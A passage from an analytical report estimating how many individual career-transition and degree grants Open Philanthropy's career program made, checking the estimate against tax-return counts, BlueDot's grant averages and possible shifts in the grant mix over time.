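The estimate of 143 to 193 grants over three and a half years works out to between 41 and 55 a year. This falls between the two counts from the tax return, which has 35 labeled payments for one year, or 90 if every unlabeled educational payment is added. The comparison is a limited check, because the return covers a single year and includes installments on older grants.

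The method also gives a rough count for the whole program. The two early-career entries, from 2021 and 2022, total $6.6 million. If half to three quarters of those grants paid for degrees, they add about 100 to 126 grants, bringing the total to roughly 240 to 320 under the narrow definition. The career program could then account for nearly all of the "250+ grants made" on the fund's page if that figure counted individual awards. This makes it more likely that the figure counts database entries.

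BlueDot's 84 career grants total $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. At that average, Open Philanthropy's $7.5 million would have paid for about 119 grants. That count is probably too low, because about half of the labeled transition payments in the tax return were no larger than BlueDot's usual $20,000 minimum. But BlueDot rarely funds degrees, so its high average suggests that full-time transition grants may now cost well over $25,000.

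Application numbers don't help estimate the number of grants either. Coefficient Giving received 474 applications to a separate call for organizations that help people move into high-impact careers, and 111 organizations reached a second stage of review. It awarded about $13 million, compared with an original estimate of about $5 million. Organizations and individuals ask for very different amounts and go through different reviews, so the call's average grant and success rate can't be used to estimate those of the career program.

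Even if the number of applications to the career program were published, it could exceed the number of applicants. Coefficient Giving asks people to submit one application for several similar courses, but separate applications for courses that lead to clearly different careers. Dividing awards by applications could therefore understate an applicant's chance of success.

### From grants to people

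Counting each pooled entry as one grant greatly understates the number of recipients. Longterm Wiki, for example, lists Open Philanthropy's February 2022 entry as a single $4.8 million grant alongside 2,625 others. At the averages used above, that entry would represent about 73 to 92 grants if half to three quarters of them paid for degrees.

Counting every grant as a new person creates a smaller error in the other direction. Cecil Abungu received two grants, and a student who withdraws temporarily and needs more money to finish the same degree can also receive a second, because Open Philanthropy treats the extra funding as a separate request.

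Repeat awards are probably uncommon. Putz described the grants as one-off by default and thought that most recipients did not reapply. He also said that staff sometimes told independent researchers that a renewal was unlikely. If one grant in ten went to someone the program had already funded, 193 grants would mean about 174 people. The share of grants that paid for degrees is much more uncertain.

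### Why a fall in money may not mean as large a fall in grants

Assuming an even spread, narrow spending fell from about $4.4 million a year in 2021 and 2022 to $2.1 million a year afterward. If the mix of grants and their average sizes stayed the same, the number of grants would also have fallen by about half.

But the mix may have shifted toward short transition grants. If degrees fell from 75% of grants to 25% and the average size of each type stayed the same, the average grant would drop from $66,250 to $38,750. The number of grants would then fall by only about a sixth, from about 66 a year to 55, while spending fell by half.

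For the number of grants to stay level, the share that paid for degrees would have had to fall from three quarters to roughly one in eight. That is hard to reconcile with the "large fraction" that Open Philanthropy expected, so the number of grants probably fell too, but by a smaller percentage than the money.

Opening the funding to people later in their careers could have counteracted this, since they may need larger grants. If the average transition grant rose to $40,000 while degrees fell to 25% of grants, $2.1 million a year would pay for only about 43 grants, about a third fewer than before.
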